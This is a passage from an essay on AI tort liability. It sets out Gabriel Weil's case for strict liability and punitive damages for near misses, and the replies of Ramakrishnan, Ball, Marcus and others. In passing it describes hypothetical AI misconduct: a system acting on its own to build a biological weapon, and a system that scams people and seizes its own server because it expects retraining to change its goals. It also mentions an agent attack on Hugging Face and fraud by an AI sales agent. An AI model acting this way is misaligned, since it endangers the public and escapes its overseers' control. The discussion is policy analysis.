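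Axios quotes two law professors who are more hopeful about existing law. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, but he thinks negligence suits can still push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University says a court doesn't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. This would help victims who can't find the error in the software, but it is less helpful when even a careful developer could not have prevented the accident.

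### Biological weapons and other near misses

Labenz asked Weil about a person who uses AI to create a pathogen that makes some people sick but fails to spread. Weil agreed that this could be a near miss, but his main example was an AI system that decides by itself to build a biological weapon and either gets caught or doesn't quite succeed. The developer would owe punitive damages for the pandemic its system had risked causing.

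He is more cautious about liability when a person misuses the system. He thinks a developer that left out a reasonable safeguard should pay. If the developer took all reasonable precautions and someone still got past them, he would compare the risks the model creates for the public with the benefits the developer can't capture in its profits. A model that makes everyone a little better at everything will also help a few terrorists, and he worries that making its developer pay for their attacks could do more harm than good. He thought it plausible that developers should always be liable for misuse of open models, whose safeguards are easy to defeat, but said this too depends on the benefits.

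This comparison weakens his argument that people who disagree about AI's dangers can still agree on liability. In misuse cases, a court would first have to decide whether releasing the model was good for society, which is what those people disagree about.

Labenz also asked what disaster the clinical trial in Weil's usual example was a near miss for. Weil said it depends on what the system could have done. If it was barely capable of running the trial, the developer may not have risked anything much worse. If it could have built a biological weapon and just happened to care only about finishing the study, the developer took a far bigger risk. Experts could run simulations and tests afterward to help a jury decide which was the case. Under that approach, even the attack on Hugging Face might not justify an enormous award. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues for a pause in building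 more powerful systems, but it also judges that today's systems are not yet willing or able to disable the power grid of the entire Northeast.

A failed attempt to take over would be a clearer warning. On AXRP, Weil imagined a system that scams people to build up resources and perhaps seizes the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down. A system might try this too early, even though waiting would improve its chances of success, because it expects further training to change its goals.

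Even if a jury could estimate the chance of extinction, current law could lead it to undervalue the loss. When someone dies, their estate can sue for what they suffered beforehand, such as pain and hospital bills, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. But in almost every state, nobody can recover damages for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil said that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since there would be no hospital bills and no surviving relatives. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far. But the rule also undervalues ordinary deaths, and he wants state legislatures to change it.

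## What do his critics say, and how does he answer?

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that most objections to his proposals came from people who doubted either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals could become law. The most detailed criticism, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes a different objection. Ramakrishnan, who thanks Weil for conversations about the article, takes the risk of AI-assisted biological terrorism seriously but thinks strict liability is mostly the wrong rule.

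### Should liability come first?

Ramakrishnan had written about the subject two years earlier with two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law should fill the gap until regulation arrives and support regulation afterward.

They saw advantages in lawsuits. Courts can judge each case on its facts as the technology changes, and companies may find it harder to win over judges in many states than officials in one agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. If a criminal uses AI to steal your bank password, you may never find out that AI was involved, so you won't sue the developer. Most cases settle before a judge can make new law, and the rest can take years or decades. Like Weil, they noted that bankruptcy limits how much a company has to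 lose. And because each company judges the danger for itself, the ones that rush ahead may be the ones that most underestimate it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should come first because it deals directly with the externality he sees as the main problem. He would handle very large harms through punitive damages. In his clinical trial example, the AI system injures 100 patients, who lose $100,000 each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would therefore collect $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

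Those awards add up to the full $2 billion. But the developer pays for the full risk only if the accident that led to the trial was certain to happen, which is also true on one reading of the formula in Weil's forum post.

He had a better answer to the worry that juries can't estimate such risks. He said that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a regulator has to make one before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine a system that has failed. He also argued that regulators are good at making companies adopt known safety techniques but bad at making them look for new ones. Van der Merwe and his coauthors had themselves written that strict liability gives companies an especially clear reason to do more than regulation requires.

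Weil conceded more to the objections that courts are slow and some developers are overconfident. He turned to legislation and compulsory insurance, and admitted that the result was "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It is much like a licensing regime, except that insurers make many of the decisions and a developer with enough capital can insure itself. It also depends on insurers being able to price the risk, which van der Merwe and colleagues thought might be impossible.

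Weil had a similar dispute with Anthropic over SB 1047. In the Noema essay, he described a letter in which the company asked California to rely on deterrence. Anthropic accepted that a developer should share liability if a catastrophe happened and its safety plan had contributed by falling short of best practices. Weil objected that best practices might not be good enough, and that nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, so Weil urged the company to support punitive damages for near misses.

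### Is AI like dynamite?

Judges often follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute writes for them. Under the third edition, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of harm despite reasonable care and is not in common use.

Weil argued in Noema that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison. Its writers argued that everyone agrees dynamite and wild animals are dangerous because people have seen the damage, whereas no AI catastrophe had happened and experts disagreed about whether one would. They also thought strict liability, which makes a developer pay regardless of its precautions, was unfair when nobody can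 guarantee how a model will behave. They gave it less than a 15% chance of adoption and added that "even Gabriel Weil" accepted that advanced AI was very unlikely to fit the legal definition.

Weil replied that this misstated his view, and he quoted his law review article to show it. He argues that training a frontier model clearly isn't a common activity, so the question is whether the risk remains highly significant despite reasonable care. He thinks the evidence supports answering yes. He had conceded only that putting any software project in this class would be a substantial innovation for courts, and that they probably wouldn't do so by applying existing doctrine mechanically.

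The correction is fair but makes little difference to a forecast of what judges will do. Both sides expected judges who followed precedent to say no, but they disagreed about whether those judges would be right. On that question, the forum writers asked for more than the Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. A risk can be foreseeable before it has caused a disaster and while some experts still doubt it. Weil also has some academic support from Renee Henson, who argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that strict liability suits AI because even its creators admit that they don't know what it can do.

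Ramakrishnan raises two harder problems. First, more companies, including foreign ones, will soon be able to build models with dangerous abilities, and the third Restatement rules out strict liability for anything in common use. Second, courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, reasoning that the danger of a gun comes from what the buyer does with it. An AI developer usually gives other people access to its model, unlike a tiger's owner, who keeps the tiger. This second problem would matter less in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the agents itself.

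### The case for negligence

The forum writers wanted to keep the fault requirement but make the developer prove it had been careful, as airlines must after an accident. Ramakrishnan also wants to keep the fault requirement, mainly because negligence law can take account of a risky activity's benefits to other people.

Suppose a chatbot's advice about safe doses of common medicines is worth $50 million a year to the public, leads to $10 million of harm, and earns the developer $5 million. A developer that must pay for all the harm loses $5 million a year by answering dosing questions, so it will make the chatbot refuse, and society will lose $40 million in net benefits. Under a negligence rule, the developer can keep answering as long as doing so is reasonable.

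In 2024, Weil answered that governments should reward such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision. A developer that receives $100 million for building AI still saves $5 million by making the chatbot refuse. The government would have to subsidize the particular kind of answer the chatbot would otherwise refuse to give, and he doubts that any legislature will design such payments for everything a general-purpose model can do.

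This is a strong objection to making developers pay for every harm, but Rhode Island's 2025 bill was much narrower, because it used a human standard of care and excluded users' claims. The objection is more damaging to the comparison with dynamite. Ramakrishnan points out that a court would have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code also helps people defend the grid. He thinks a court could draw that line only by weighing risks against benefits, as negligence law already does.

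Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim, repeated in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, that negligence law won't ask whether a developer should have released a model at all. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model despite a danger nobody can predict or prevent can itself be careless. In a 2014 case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Society accepts the risks of driving, so courts don't second-guess ordinary car trips, but no such custom protects the release of a dangerous AI system. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI, for example, answered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by saying it had tested the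 model thoroughly.

If Ramakrishnan is right, the gap in the law is much smaller than Weil says. But the Pennsylvania rule covers drugs that nobody should take, whereas an AI model might help millions of people and very occasionally do terrible harm. A jury could reasonably decide that releasing such a model was worthwhile, and an injured bystander would then get nothing. Ramakrishnan is willing to accept that result in some cases to avoid suppressing useful technology. Weil would make the developer pay, and the developer would pass the cost on to the customers who benefit.

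They also disagree about which rule works better when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
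| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The company's expected loss is small because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, it would choose the basic program, which would cost it $60 million including the expected loss, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, if courts excused any company that had bought the advanced program, it would buy that program because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better in that case. But if courts required the comprehensive program, the company would save money by buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

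The punitive damages Weil wants could do better than either rule. They would add the expected harm that the company can't pay for, $1.95 billion with the basic program and $195 million with the comprehensive one, which would make the comprehensive program the cheapest choice. But this still depends on smaller accidents being common.

Ramakrishnan would bring negligence law closer to Weil's position. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person, he would let the jury infer from the behavior alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Under either version, a developer that had taken reasonable care could still win. He also wants developers to owe a duty of care in some cases of financial or emotional harm, so that the victim of an AI sales agent's fraud could sue. Rhode Island's 2025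 bill probably would not have helped that victim.

His last concern is that any kind of liability gives a company a reason not to test its model for dangers, because the tests create evidence that victims can use against it. Strict liability helps a little because victims don't have to prove fault, but the records could still lead to punitive damages. Weil's version would reduce the advantage of ignorance by counting what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, though a jury would still find it hard to estimate a risk that nobody had investigated.

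Ramakrishnan concludes that independent experts or officials need legal power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. He was less worried in September 2024, when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature. He has changed his mind because he thinks highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

### Would lawsuits slow AI down?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is more worried about the spread of liability in general. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he notes that many innovative American technologies, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers, have had some legal protection from lawsuits. Software has had it in practice, because most tort claims involve physical harm and customers agree to contracts that disclaim the developer's liability. Manufacturers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers,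 until courts rejected them in the twentieth century. Ball fears that judges will also reject AI developers' disclaimers, and that even a narrow liability law will gradually expand.

The history he relies on includes moves both toward and away from strict liability. He had to correct *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, where he had written that strict liability applies to badly designed products. That was true for several decades, but in 1998 the American Law Institute moved design cases back toward something more like negligence.

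In Noema, Weil answers the worry about innovation by arguing that liability holds back a new system only when its expected harm begins to rival its benefits, and that society should want caution at that point. This assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits, which Ramakrishnan disputes. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market, and he cites research that credits legal protection for manufacturers with reviving the industry.

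Ball instead suggests letting AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less. In return, the AI company would be shielded from tort suits. Ball says the contracts could also provide for compensating bystanders, but bystanders have no part in the negotiation. Without a right to sue, they would depend on two companies choosing to protect them, or on legislators requiring it. Weil made the same distinction between users and bystanders when he discussed SB 813.

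Ball concedes that contracts would not be enough for catastrophes, but he doubts that liability alone would be enough either. He thinks the evidence shows that managers tend to ignore extreme risks. Compulsory insurance would get around that, but only up to the policy's limit. For harm above the limit, Weil relies on punitive damages, which an executive who doesn't expect an accident can also ignore.

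### What liability can't do

Weil himself has also acknowledged limits to liability. In *The limits of liability*, he wrote that it would do little if governments took over the leading AI companies, because the law often protects governments from lawsuits and officials care more about political consequences than about damages. In his reply in Lawfare, he noted that a government takeover would also weaken most ordinary regulation. He also doubted that private companies could keep out hackers working for foreign states, so he thought security rules and direct government help might be necessary.

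Liability can't supply public goods such as safety research either, which is why Weil supports prizes and subsidies. It also doesn't suit harm that spreads through a whole society, such as election interference. Some chains of events are too long for a court to follow. For example, Meta might release an open model that helps Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI might respond by rushing out a system that injures someone. Weil doesn't think the victim could plausibly sue Meta, and he suggested open models might need direct regulation. Developers could also move to countries with weaker laws. Weil would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforce each other's court judgments, but he admits it may not be feasible. If dangerous systems seem unlikely to give any warning before a catastrophe, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the Food and Drug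 Administration does for medicines.

Weil and van der Merwe's group both want liability and regulation, but they disagree about which to rely on more. Some of liability's newer supporters want it instead of regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected to this in September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed that companies should pay for the damage they do, but he criticized the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks for treating that as a reason not to regulate. He pointed out that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more.

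Weil doesn't make the argument that Marcus attacks, though opponents of regulation could use parts of his case. He has written that some safety rules may achieve almost nothing or even do harm. He has also rejected a comparison with nuclear power, arguing that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. The same reply would work against Marcus's comparison with aviation, but only for rules about how to build a safe system. A regulator can make companies test their models, report accidents and let outsiders inspect their work without knowing how to build a safe system itself.
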